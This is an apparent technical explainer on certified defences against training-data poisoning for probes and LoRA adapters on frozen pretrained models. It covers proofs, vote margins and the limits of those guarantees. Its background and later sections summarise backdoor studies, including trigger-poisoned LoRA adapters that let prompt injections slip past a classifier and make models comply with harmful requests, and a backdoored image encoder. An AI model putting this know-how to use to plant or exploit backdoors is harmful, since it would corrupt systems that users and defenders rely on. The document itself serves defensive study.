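# Certified partition aggregation over linear probes and adapters on frozen pretrained models

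## Background: data poisoning, frozen models and small trained heads

Partition aggregation trains a classifier so that a limited number of corrupted training examples provably cannot change its prediction on a given input. The trainer divides the dataset into disjoint shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. Each corrupted example is in only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced the standard form, Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), in which each model is a complete neural network.

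In the variant treated here, the voters are much smaller. They share one large pretrained network, the backbone, whose weights stay fixed. Each voter has its own head, a small part on top of the backbone or inside it, trained on one shard of the fine-tuning data. The guarantee covers tampering with the fine-tuning data but not with the data used to train the backbone.

### Data poisoning

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds, deletes or alters training examples to change what the trained model predicts. The victim trains on the data without knowing about the changes. The attacker may alter only an example's label, such as by marking a spam message as legitimate, only its input, or both. An example with an altered input and a correct label is hard to catch by inspection. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by which of these parts they alter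 and by the attacker's goal.

An untargeted attack aims to make the model worse overall. In an early example from the taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST (2025), researchers added spam padded with long runs of words from ordinary mail to a spam filter's training data, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. The owner can usually detect such broad damage by measuring the model's accuracy.

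A targeted attack aims to change a model's predictions on one or a few inputs without affecting its overall accuracy. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who corrupts the lender's training data so that the model approves their application. Such an attack may need to corrupt very little data. In a dataset of thousands of handwritten digits, they found that changing two training labels was enough for some linear classifier to fit the altered labels and read a test image of a 0 as a 4.

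Backdoor attacks add a trigger, a pattern that the attacker can later put into any input. BadNets (2017), the first such attack, stamped a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier treated ordinary images normally but assigned that class to anything with the patch. Ordinary testing misses the problem because the owner does not know the trigger.

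The success of a poisoning attack seems to depend more on the absolute number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. One hundred documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate. A defender therefore cannot count on clean data to dilute the poison, so it makes sense to state a guarantee as a number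 of poisoned examples.

### What a certificate guarantees

Most defences against poisoning are empirical. They filter out training examples that look like outliers, try to reconstruct the trigger, or prune the trained network, and researchers test them by measuring how often known attacks still succeed. A defence that does well on these tests may still fail against a new attack. NIST notes that filtering works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data than when the attack is stealthy, and that two well-known filters failed against backdoors in malware classifiers where the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2022) write in *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* that attackers who adapt to an empirical defence often break it.

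A certificate is a proof about a particular prediction. Write f_D for the classifier that a fixed training procedure produces from the dataset D. The prediction on an input x has certified radius r if

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every dataset D′ that differs from D by at most r insertions and deletions.

The proof has to cover every such D′, including ones that no known attack would produce. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "truck" with a certified radius of nine. An attacker who knows the whole training procedure can insert any nine examples, and the retrained classifier will still label the photograph "truck". The proof doesn't cover ten insertions, so the label may then change. A wrong label can also have a large radius, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least some stated size.

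A certificate against nine inserted images is realistic. Levine and Feizi achieved this for at least half of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images.

The definition also covers backdoors, because x can be an input that already carries the trigger. If the prediction on that input has radius nine, nine poisoned examples cannot change it. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this protects the user only if the trigger would not affect a model trained on clean data. It does not help against a patch that covers a whole truck, for example, because such a patch would fool any classifier.

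Certified radii tend to underestimate robustness. Gupta and colleagues proved that, even for linear classifiers and an attacker who can only change labels, deciding whether fewer than a given number of changes could alter a prediction is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Practical certificates instead give a number of changes that is provably safe, though the number needed to alter the prediction may be much higher.

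### The frozen backbone and three kinds of head

Pretraining means training a network on a large, general dataset before choosing a particular task. A typical example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to produce similar outputs for an image and its own caption and dissimilar outputs for mismatched pairs. The version of the image encoder that Liu and colleagues used turns any picture x into a list of 1,024 numbers, called its feature vector and written φ(x) below. A good encoder gives pictures with similar content similar feature vectors, so a very simple rule can often tell the classes apart.

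To freeze the backbone is to leave its weights unchanged while training on the new task. What remains to be trained is the head.

The simplest head is a linear probe. It computes one score per class,

z = Wφ(x) + b,

and predicts the class with the highest score. If there are C classes and the feature vector has d entries, W is a matrix with C rows and d columns, and b is a list of C numbers. A ten-class probe on the CLIP features above has 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 weights plus ten offsets. For a 200-class task such as Tiny-ImageNet the count rises to 204,800 weights, which is still tiny by the standards of neural networks.

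A LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation) works inside the backbone. Take one layer with a weight matrix W of d rows and d columns. The adapter leaves W alone and adds a trained correction, so that the layer computes with

W + BA,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d. Implementations usually multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor as well. As Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, set out, this reduces the number of trained parameters in the layer from d² to 2dr. For d = 4,096 and r = 16, that means 131,072 parameters in place of 16,777,216, a reduction by a factor of 128. In the usual set-up B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the behaviour of the backbone. A trainer normally attaches such corrections to many layers at once.

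Linear probes on the same backbone all take the same feature vector as input. An adapter changes how the features are computed, so two adapters on the same backbone produce different features for the same input.

The few-shot prototype classifier is for tasks with only a handful of labelled examples per class. It involves no gradient training at all. For each class c, it averages the feature vectors of the m available examples,

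p_c = (φ(x₁) + … + φ(x_m)) / m,

and it assigns a new input to the class whose average, or prototype, lies nearest to φ(x). With five examples per class, a single poisoned one carries a fifth of the weight in its prototype and can drag the average a long way. NIST lists a certified defence for this few-shot setting, FCert, alongside DPA.

### Poisoned data can corrupt an adapter

One might hope that a frozen backbone and a small head leave too little room for a backdoor. Experiments from 2026 show otherwise.

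Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open language model, to classify prompts as benign or as prompt injections, meaning text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions. Lelle added poisoned examples to a clean training set of 546. These were copies of injection prompts that opened with a trigger, a reference to an internet standards document, and were labeled "benign". Ten copies had almost no effect. With fifteen, the trigger got about 30% of injections past the classifier, and with 23 to 25, roughly 4% of the training data, it got more than 90% past, and up to all of them. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% throughout, so a standard accuracy test would have missed the attack. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was easier to corrupt, and five poisoned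 examples were enough for the trigger to work more than half the time.

This is one small dataset, and the thresholds will differ elsewhere, but other work supports the general finding. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, trained adapters for school mathematics problems on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and poisoned 5% of the examples. Across five kinds of backdoor, the trigger made the models give the attacker's desired response to a harmful request about three times in four on average. None of the empirical defences the paper tested prevented the attack. Three existing ones left the success rate roughly unchanged, while the paper's new method, which steers the adapted model's internal activations back towards those of the trusted backbone, reduced the average to between 39% and 50%.

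In both papers, the attacker publishes a bad adapter for others to download. Partition aggregation does not address this threat, because a vote over shards does not help someone who downloads a finished adapter. In the experiments, however, the harm came from the training examples, so the results should also apply to an honest trainer who has collected bad data from contractors, users or the web.

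Whether LoRA is more fragile than training all the weights depends on the attack. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared the two on BERT-large over six text-classification tasks. Randomly flipped labels hurt the adapters more than full fine-tuning, but backdoors were harder to implant in the adapters. Raising the rank r helped against flipped labels and made backdoors easier to implant. Lelle also found that backdoors worked better at higher rank. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked about half the time on adapters of rank 8 and every time on adapters of rank 16 or 32. So no choice of rank seems to deal with both problems. Liang and colleagues also derive the trade-off from a mathematical analysis of training in very wide networks, but their theorems describe how low-rank training tends to behave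 and do not certify that a particular prediction will survive a given number of poisoned examples.

### Two objections to voting with full networks

Partition aggregation certifies individual predictions, but in its original form it requires training and storing a separate network for each of the k shards, and running all k networks for every prediction. According to Wang and Feizi, a prediction takes k times as much computation as with a single model if each network keeps the usual architecture, but they brought the total training time below that of one full network by making each network narrower.

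Partitioning also lowers accuracy, and this problem is harder to engineer away. With k shards, each network trains on only 1/k of the data. If the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are divided into 250 shards, each network gets 200 images, about twenty per class, and must learn all its visual features from them. Networks trained on so little data make many mistakes and disagree with one another. Because the certified radius grows with the winning class's lead in the vote, this disagreement weakens the guarantee as well as reducing accuracy. Using fewer shards makes each network more accurate, but it also leaves fewer votes for an attacker to overturn.

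Small heads might ease the first problem because the voters share the backbone's computation. With linear probes, the backbone processes an input once, and each additional voter adds one small matrix multiplication. Small heads might ease the second problem because the backbone has already learned useful features from its pretraining data, so a head may need only a few labelled examples to become a competent voter.

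## How a vote over heads yields a certificate

To apply Deep Partition Aggregation to a frozen backbone, the trainer picks a number of shards k and a hash function h, a fixed rule that turns any training example into a whole number. An example t goes to the shard whose number is the remainder when h(t) is divided by k. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values as h. The trainer then trains one head on each shard, and the k heads vote. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed numbering.

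The hash must depend only on the example itself, so that inserting or deleting one example leaves all the others in the same shards. If the trainer instead assigned examples to shards in turn by their position in the file, an attacker who inserted one example at the top would move every later example to a different shard and change every head's training data.

Training must also be repeatable, so that the same shard always produces the same head. Levine and Feizi sort the examples within each shard before training and fix the random seed, using a different seed for each shard to make the voters' mistakes less alike. The training of a head must not use anything computed from the whole dataset. The code they started from rescaled images with constants derived from the entire training set, so they replaced these with constants for each shard. With linear probes, the corresponding mistake would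 be to centre the feature vectors on their mean over all the fine-tuning data, because one extreme poisoned example could then shift the inputs of every head.

### The theorem and its proof

Let n_c be the number of heads that vote for class c on the input x, and let a be the winning class. For each rival class b, let t_b be 1 if b would win a tie against a, and 0 if a would win it. Levine and Feizi prove that the prediction has certified radius

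r = ⌊(n_a − max(n_b + t_b)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum runs over all the rivals b and the brackets mean rounding down. No combination of r or fewer insertions and deletions can change the prediction.

The proof is short. Take any dataset D′ that differs from D by at most r insertions and deletions. Each of these changes the contents of one shard, so at most r shards differ between D and D′. The heads on all the other shards have the same training data as before, and since training is repeatable they cast the same votes. The winner a therefore loses at most r votes, and any rival b gains at most r:

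n_a(D′) ≥ n_a(D) − r and n_b(D′) ≤ n_b(D) + r.

By the definition of r, n_a(D) − n_b(D) is at least 2r + t_b for every rival. Hence n_a(D′) ≥ n_b(D′) + t_b, which is exactly the condition for a to beat b or win the tie. ∎

Suppose 100 heads classify a photograph, and 70 vote "truck", 20 "car" and 10 "ship". The margin is 50 votes. Each vote an attacker changes from "truck" to "car" reduces the margin by two, so 25 changes produce a 45–45 tie. If ties favour "truck", the label stays the same and the radius is 25. If they favour "car", the 25th change flips the label, so the radius is ⌊49/2⌋ = 24.

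Some papers omit the tie-breaking term and accept a slightly smaller certificate. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies the vote to fine-tuned language models and certifies r changes when the winner leads the runner-up by at least 2r + 1 votes. With a lead of 50 votes, this certifies 24 changes, regardless of how ties are broken.

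As Ghitu and Wicker point out, the certificate does not require clean training data. The trainer computes r from the votes of heads trained on the available data, which may already contain poison. Distance between datasets is symmetric, so if an attacker has inserted at most 24 examples, the clean dataset is within 24 deletions of the poisoned one, and a vote over heads trained on the clean dataset would also have chosen "truck". If the attacker has inserted more than 24, the guarantee no longer holds, and the attacker may have caused even a large margin.

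The formula also limits r to at most k/2, because the winner can have at most k votes and a rival can have as few as zero. A hundred heads can therefore certify at most 50 insertions or deletions, even when they all agree. This limit matters for small fine-tuning sets. To certify a prediction against the 25 or so poisoned prompts that Lelle added to 546 clean ones, a trainer would need at least 50 shards of about eleven examples each, and with exactly 50 shards, all the adapters would have to agree.

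Adding shards raises the maximum possible radius but not necessarily the radius achieved. With 50 shards on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached a median radius of nine out of a possible 25. With 250 shards the maximum rose to 125, but the median fell to five because the average accuracy of a single network dropped from 56% to 35%. With 1,000 shards the vote classified fewer than half of the test images correctly even without an attack, so there was no median radius.

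The theorem pessimistically assumes that one changed label can flip a head's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) single out this assumption in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. A certificate that rests on it is a black-box certificate, since it uses only the votes and not how the heads work. Many real heads would keep the same vote despite one bad example among fifty, and a white-box certificate can take advantage of that because it uses the known form of the head.

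The theorem also covers the worst-case placement, in which an attacker puts every poisoned example in a different shard, and always in one whose head was voting for the winner. If 25 insertions fell among the 100 shards at random, they would hit only about 22 different shards, and only about 16 of those shards' heads would have been voting "truck". Even if every affected head switched to "car", the margin would typically fall from 50 to about 17.

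Whether an attacker can target particular shards depends on the hash. Wang and Feizi found that researchers had wrongly assumed attackers can pick their shard at will, because a sum of pixel values looks easy to manipulate. They propose a weighted sum instead, in which the trainer chooses a large prime p, draws a random weight between 0 and p − 1 for each entry of the input, and takes the weighted sum modulo p. Any two different inputs receive the same value with probability at most 1/p. With p just above 2⁴⁸ and two independent sets of weights, the chance of even one collision among the 1.28 million images of ImageNet was about 10⁻¹⁷. Sorting by hash value is also faster than sorting by raw pixels. The better hash makes it harder for a real attacker to target a shard but doesn't change r, which already holds against an attacker who can choose every shard.

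### Counting insertions, deletions and alterations

The proof guarantees that the outcome of the vote stays the same if at most r shards change. The number of examples this covers depends on what the attacker does to them.

An insertion or a deletion changes one shard. Levine and Feizi count an alteration as two changes because it amounts to a deletion followed by an insertion. When an attacker edits a photograph, its hash value usually changes, and the edited version may land in another shard. One shard then loses a clean example and another gains a poisoned one, which can change two votes. With 100 shards and a hash that spreads examples evenly, an edited photograph stays in its old shard only about one time in a hundred, and an attacker who can influence the hash has an incentive to move it.

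An alteration affects only one shard if it leaves the hash value, or at least its remainder, unchanged. The most useful case is a changed label. If h depends only on the input, a relabelled photograph stays in the same shard, and the attacker affects only one head. Levine and Feizi's pixel sum has this property, as do the hashes in several later papers. A trainer could get the same protection against edited inputs by hashing a permanent record number instead of the content, provided the attacker cannot change the numbers.

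For a prediction that survives changes in any 24 shards, the numbers are as follows.

| What the attacker does to each example | Shards changed per example | Examples certified |
|---|---|---|
| Inserts it | 1 | 24 |
| Deletes it | 1 | 24 |
| Changes its label, with a hash that ignores labels | 1 | 24 |
| Changes its label, with a hash that reads labels | up to 2 | 12 |
| Edits its input, with a hash of the content | up to 2 | 12 |

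If the attacker can change only labels, the trainer does not need a hash. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case, Semi-Supervised DPA, sorts the unlabelled inputs and assigns them to shards in turn, which makes the shards equal in size. A hash produces uneven shards, and the small ones tend to lose more accuracy than the large ones gain. On MNIST with 3,000 shards, assigning inputs in sorted order raised the median radius from 606 label changes to 645. The method fails against insertions, as assignment by file position does, because one new image shifts every image sorted after it.

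Semi-Supervised DPA is also an early example of a vote over heads. The attacker can change only labels, so Levine and Feizi trained a single feature extractor on all the inputs without using labels. For CIFAR-10, they then trained one linear classifier per shard on the extractor's features. Changed labels could therefore affect the linear classifiers but not the extractor.

### Bagging: random subsamples in place of shards

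Bagging is a much older way of combining classifiers. The trainer draws many random subsamples of the training data, trains a classifier on each and takes a vote among them. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) proved that this vote also has a certified radius. The subsamples may overlap, so a poisoned example can reach several heads. But if the subsamples are small and poisoned examples are rare, most subsamples contain no poison.

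Suppose an attacker has altered 70 of a dataset's 5,000 examples, and each subsample consists of 30 examples drawn with replacement. Each draw misses the altered examples with probability 4,930/5,000 = 0.986, so all 30 miss them with probability 0.986³⁰, or about 65.5%. The attacker can therefore influence only about 34.5% of the subsamples.

To turn this into a certificate, Jia and colleagues consider all possible subsamples of size s. Let p_a be the probability that a head trained on a random subsample votes for the winner a, and let p_b be the same probability for the strongest rival. In practice the trainer knows only a lower bound on p_a and an upper bound on p_b. Write G for the gap between these two bounds. If the dataset has n examples and the poisoned one has n′, the certified radius is the largest r for which

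(n′/n)ˢ − 2·((max(n, n′) − r)/n)ˢ + 1 < G

holds for every n′ from n − r to n + r. (The exact condition also subtracts two rounding terms from G, each smaller than 1/nˢ and so negligible.)

The condition is easier to read when the attacker only alters examples, so that n′ = n. It then becomes

2·(1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ) < G.

The expression (1 − r/n)ˢ is the share of clean subsamples, 65.5% in the example. In the worst case, the vote from every poisoned subsample changes from a to b, which narrows the gap by twice the poisoned share. The prediction is safe if the original gap was larger than that. Deep Partition Aggregation uses the same argument, with numbers of shards instead of shares of subsamples.

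With 70 altered examples, the gap must exceed 69 percentage points. If the trainer can show that a head votes for the winner at least 85% of the time and for the strongest rival at most 15% of the time, the gap is 70 points, and solving for r gives a radius of 71 alterations.

Bagging and the partition vote count alterations differently. Jia and colleagues count an alteration as one poisoned example, so a bagging radius of 71 covers 71 edited photographs, while a DPA radius of 71 covers only 35 if the edits can move them between shards. Bagging is also more robust to deletions. With the same gap of 70 points, the radius is 89 against an attacker who can only insert examples and 196 against one who can only delete them. A deletion makes some subsamples impossible, but it cannot add anything harmful to the ones that remain. An attacker who can insert, delete and alter examples can do no better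 here than to alter them, so the general radius is also 71.

#### Estimating the vote

The probabilities p_a and p_b are defined over all nˢ possible subsamples, far too many to train on. Jia and colleagues therefore train N heads on N random subsamples, count the votes, and bound p_a and p_b with the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to estimate the range of an unknown probability from counts of successes and failures. The trainer chooses the allowed chance of error, α. If the bounds do not separate the winner from its strongest rival, the classifier abstains.

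The method uses the same N heads for every test input, so it has to divide α among the inputs. Jia and colleagues set α to 0.001 and certified 10,000 test images in ten classes, which allows an error probability of one in ten million per image and one in a hundred million per class. With probability at least 99.9%, every radius they report is correct.

Such strictness weakens the certificate when there are few heads. Even if all N heads agree, the lower bound on p_a is only (10⁻⁸)^(1/N), which is about 83% for 100 heads and 98% for 1,000. In the dataset of 5,000 examples with subsamples of 30, a unanimous vote of 100 heads would certify 66 alterations, a unanimous vote of 1,000 would certify 108, and no number of heads could certify more than 114. Heads that take little compute to train are therefore especially useful for bagging, because each additional head tightens the estimate and, unlike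 in a partition, takes no data away from the others.

Jia and colleagues tried bagging with features extracted from the CIFAR-10 images by Inception-v3, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. They trained the voters on these features, and certified accuracy was much higher than when they trained networks from scratch. They assumed that nobody had poisoned the pretrained network.

They also proved that their radius is tight. For any larger number of poisoned examples, some way of training the heads matches the observed probabilities but makes the predicted class lose or tie the vote. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires information about the heads beyond those probabilities. The theorem also allows for randomness in training, which the proof for Deep Partition Aggregation does not.

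#### Random subsamples compared with disjoint shards

Levine and Feizi argue that disjoint shards lose very little compared with random subsets drawn without replacement. In their example, a dataset the size of MNIST has 60,000 images, 50 labels per voter and 200 changed labels. Random subsets would expose 15.4% of the voters to a changed label, compared with at most 16.7% for disjoint shards. Disjoint shards also need no probability estimates and carry no chance of error.

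The difference grows when a larger share of the data is poisoned. With 5,000 examples and 30 per head, there would be about 167 shards, and 70 changed labels could affect 42% of them, compared with 34.5% of the random subsamples used in bagging. If the attacker edits inputs and the hash moves them to different shards, each edit could affect two shards, so 70 edits could affect 140, or 84%. Bagging may therefore give the larger guarantee for a small fine-tuning set when the attacker can edit examples, provided there is enough compute to train thousands of heads.

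In published results, shards certify more images than random subsamples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that Deep Partition Aggregation certified more than 46% of CIFAR-10 test images against ten poisoned examples and about 34% against twenty. Methods based on random subsamples certified fewer than 40% and 25% respectively, with a 0.1% chance of error. These figures come from complete networks, and the random methods certified against a somewhat broader attack, so they do not establish which approach is better for small heads. Random subsampling has another drawback for online services, whatever the size of the head. A fixed α covers a fixed number of test inputs, so as new inputs arrive, the service must either accept a growing chance of at least one error or use increasingly strict bounds.

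### Finite Aggregation: overlapping shards

Wang and colleagues also wanted to reuse each example, as bagging does, without giving up certainty. Their method, Finite Aggregation, adds a second whole number, d. A hash divides the data into kd small buckets, and a fixed rule copies each bucket into d of kd larger subsets, so that each subset consists of d buckets. One head is trained on each subset. With k = 3 and d = 3, there are nine buckets and nine heads, and each head uses three buckets, a third of the data. For any d, a head is trained on 1/k of the data on average, as in a partition into k shards. With d = 1, the method is Deep Partition Aggregation.

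A poisoned example can now affect d heads, but there are d times as many heads, so the share it can affect is still 1/k. The gain comes from counting more exactly how much those heads can change the margin. The theorem for disjoint shards assumes that every poisoned example reduces the margin by two votes, as though it always affected a head that was voting for the winner. In Finite Aggregation, the trainer can look up which d heads are trained on each bucket and how they vote. Switching a vote from the winner to the rival reduces the margin by two, switching one from a third class to the rival reduces it by one, and a head that already votes for the rival can't reduce it any further.

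Let p_a,j be the share of the d heads fed by bucket j that vote for the winner a, and p_b,j the share that vote for the rival b. One poisoned example in bucket j closes the gap in vote shares by at most

(1 + p_a,j − p_b,j) / k.

The loss from one bucket can reach 2/k, which Deep Partition Aggregation always assumes, but only if all d heads vote for the winner. To certify r insertions and deletions, the trainer adds up the losses from the r most damaging buckets and checks, for every rival, that the sum does not exceed the actual gap. If ties would go to the rival, the trainer first subtracts one vote, or 1/(kd), from the gap.

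Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six heads, of which three vote "cat" and one each "dog", "deer" and "bird", so "cat" leads by two votes. Under Deep Partition Aggregation, one poisoned example could change a "cat" vote to "dog" and produce a tie. With d = 2 and twelve heads voting in the same proportions, "cat" gets six votes and the others two each, a margin of four. If each bucket feeds two heads that disagree with each other, the most harmful poisoned example changes one "cat" vote and one "deer" or "bird" vote to "dog". This reduces the margin by three, and "cat" still wins by one vote.

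In their experiments with complete networks, the improvement was consistent but modest for the extra training involved. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50, raising d from 1 to 32 increased the share of test images certified against ten insertions or deletions from 46.4% to 50.3%, but required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. Compared with the ordinary certificate for the same 1,600 networks, the closer accounting enlarged the radius of about 38% of the test images, by little more than one example on average. The gain was larger on MNIST with k = 1,200, where d = 32 enlarged the radius of 58% of the images by about 18 examples on average. The vote's accuracy without poison hardly changed.

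A further 1,550 linear probes on stored feature vectors take little computation, so the objection to the added computation is much weaker for probes. LoRA adapters still take a lot of computation, since each adapter needs its own pass through the backbone.

As d grows without limit, Finite Aggregation becomes a form of random subsampling in which each head is trained on each example with probability 1/k. Wang and colleagues also derive a certificate for this limit, which uses the votes of the heads trained on a particular example, whereas the bagging certificate uses only the overall vote gap. Finite Aggregation approximates the random vote with a finite number of heads, keeps the record of which heads were trained on each example, and gives a certificate that holds with certainty.

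### Run-Off Election: a second round of voting

In a plain vote, the heads that choose neither of the two leading classes contribute nothing to the margin, although their class scores usually favour one of the two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores in a second round. The heads first vote as usual, then each head votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher.

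Of the 100 heads, 70 voted for "truck", 20 for "car" and 10 for "ship". Ties favour "truck" over both rivals and "car" over "ship". If eight of the ten "ship" heads score "truck" above "car", "truck" wins the run-off against "car" by 78 to 22. The margin grows from 50 to 56, so an attacker must change 29 heads to reverse the run-off, compared with 26 for the plain vote.

But two rounds also give an attacker more ways to win, and the certificate has to cover them all.

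- The attacker can make "car" win the run-off. This takes 29 changed heads.
- The attacker can keep "truck" out of the run-off by lifting both "car" and "ship" above it in the first round. Each vote taken from "truck" closes the gap to one rival by two and to the other by one. Lifting both takes 38 changed heads.
- The attacker can lift "ship" above "car" in the first round, so that "truck" faces a different opponent, and then make "ship" win. Overtaking "car" takes only six changes. Suppose that 15 of the 20 "car" heads prefer "truck" to "ship", so that "truck" would beat "ship" by 85 to 15. Reversing that takes 36.

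On the third route, the same changed heads may serve both purposes, so the certificate uses the larger of the two numbers, 36, rather than their sum. For the second route, Rezaei and colleagues find the attacker's best division of effort by dynamic programming, which builds the solution from those for smaller gaps. An attack here needs at least 29 changed heads, so the certified radius is 28, compared with 25 for the plain vote.

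A run-off can also shrink the radius. If all ten "ship" heads voted for "car" in the second round, it would end 70 to 30 and the radius would fall to 20. A run-off helps when more than half of the heads whose first choice was eliminated vote for the winner, which is more likely when the winner is the right answer.

Rezaei and colleagues found that adding a run-off to Deep Partition Aggregation usually helps. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, it raised the share of test images certified against 40 insertions or deletions from 19.0% to 23.2%, using the same networks. With 50 shards and 15 or more poisoned examples, it did at least as well as Finite Aggregation with d = 32, using about a thirty-second of the training compute. The gain was smaller for small attacks, and on German traffic signs it was occasionally slightly negative. Accuracy without poison also fell a little in some settings, because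 heads that had the answer wrong also vote in the second round.

The paper reports much larger gains, of up to 27 percentage points over Finite Aggregation, but these come mostly from training 32 networks on each shard with different random seeds and averaging their scores before the vote. The run-off accounts for little of them. On CIFAR-10 with 50 shards, averaging alone certified 47.0% of images against 20 poisoned examples, and the run-off added 0.7 points. Averaging over seeds would probably do little for linear probes, because their usual training objective is convex and different seeds lead to nearly the same probe. It could help adapters more, but the training compute grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

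The run-off suits lightweight heads because it needs no further training and uses scores that every head has already computed. However, it depends on those scores being informative. A head trained on 50 examples in a 200-class task has no training examples for most of the classes, so its ranking of any two of those classes may be close to noise.

Both refinements exploit disagreement among the heads, so they help less as the heads improve. The table below gives certified radii for two votes with k = 100 and ties broken in the winner's favour. The figures for Finite Aggregation are upper limits, reached only if, for each bucket, the heads it feeds vote in the same proportions as all the heads. The run-off figures assume that 80% of the leftover heads side with the winner in the top row, and that the single leftover head does so in the bottom row.

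| Vote (%) | Plain vote | Finite Aggregation, at best | Run-Off Election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 25 | 33 | 28 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 48 | 49 | 49 |

If a good backbone makes nearly all the heads agree, the plain vote's certified radius is already close to its maximum of k/2, and neither method can raise it above that. A trainer who wants a much larger radius then has to use more shards or show that a single poisoned example cannot flip a head.

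## Why the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data

Every certificate described so far counts only poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, not those in the data used to pretrain the backbone. This restriction comes from the proof.

### The premises

The proof for disjoint shards assumes that each training example reaches only one head. It also assumes that a head's vote on an input depends only on that head's shard and on things the attacker cannot influence, which include the backbone, the training settings, the hash and the random seeds.

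Head i casts the vote v(D_i, θ, x) on input x, where D_i is shard i and θ is everything the heads share. The proof compares this with v(D_i′, θ, x), the vote after the attack. If the attacker leaves shard i unchanged, the two votes are identical. But if the attacker can also change θ to θ′, the vote becomes v(D_i, θ′, x), which may differ from the original for all k heads even if every shard is clean. In the worst case, one poisoned image in the pretraining data changes all k votes, so the certified radius for pretraining examples is zero.

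Bagging, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election have the same limit. They distribute the fine-tuning data or count the votes differently, but their heads still share θ.

The attacker is allowed to know the backbone's parameters θ. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024), a certified defence for few-shot classifiers, assumes an attacker who knows these parameters, all the clean examples and the whole algorithm. The voting certificates also hold against such an attacker, because the proof requires θ to stay fixed but doesn't require it to be secret.

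When the pretraining and fine-tuning data both come from the web, an attacker may be able to influence the pretrained weights θ. A photograph that the attacker posts online may end up in both datasets, and the certificate covers only the copy in the fine-tuning data.

### A backdoored backbone

Suppose an attacker has altered a backbone so that every photograph with a small yellow square gets the same feature vector, one typical of cars. All other photographs keep their usual features. A trainer downloads this backbone, collects a clean fine-tuning set, splits it into 100 shards and trains a linear probe on each. Each probe learns from the clean examples to label such a vector "car".

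Someone now submits a photograph of a truck with a yellow square on it. All 100 probes vote "car". If ties favour "car", the certified radius is 50, the largest possible with 100 probes.

The certificate is valid, because no set of 50 insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data would change the label, but the label is wrong. A user who took the radius as a measure of trustworthiness would trust this prediction more than a correct "truck" with 70 votes out of 100. More shards would only raise the radius. More accurate heads wouldn't help either, because an accurate head reliably labels a car's feature vector "car". A test on ordinary photographs would give the same certified accuracy as it would with a clean backbone, because the features of ordinary photographs have not changed.

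In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) carried out an attack much like this one. They further trained a clean image encoder so that pictures with a trigger would get features similar to those of a few reference pictures from the attacker's chosen class. The training also kept the features of the reference pictures and of ordinary pictures close to their original values. The attacker needs some unlabelled pictures and at least one reference picture, but no access to the data on which the victim later trains a classifier.

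In one experiment, they backdoored an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, then trained a traffic-sign classifier on its features using clean images. The trigger produced the attacker's label 99% of the time. In most of the experiments, accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than one percentage point. The attack also worked on an encoder released by Google and on OpenAI's CLIP. Two tools for detecting backdoored classifiers missed the backdoor, and a certified defence against small patches gave too weak a guarantee to help.

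Jia and colleagues attacked single classifiers rather than votes, but probes on one backbone all receive the same corrupted features, so there is little reason to expect them to disagree. This is less clear for LoRA adapters, because each adapter changes the features. Training on clean data might weaken the backdoor in some of them, but the certificate does not guarantee that it will.

### Other ways to reach every head

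The backbone is the largest component the heads share, but any quantity computed from the whole fine-tuning set causes the same problem if it is used to train every head. Levine and Feizi originally computed normalisation constants from the whole training set, then recomputed them for each shard. They call the original constants a minor error, which may be true of the effect on accuracy but not of the effect on the proof. With a frozen backbone, the trainer can avoid this by using the constants published with it.

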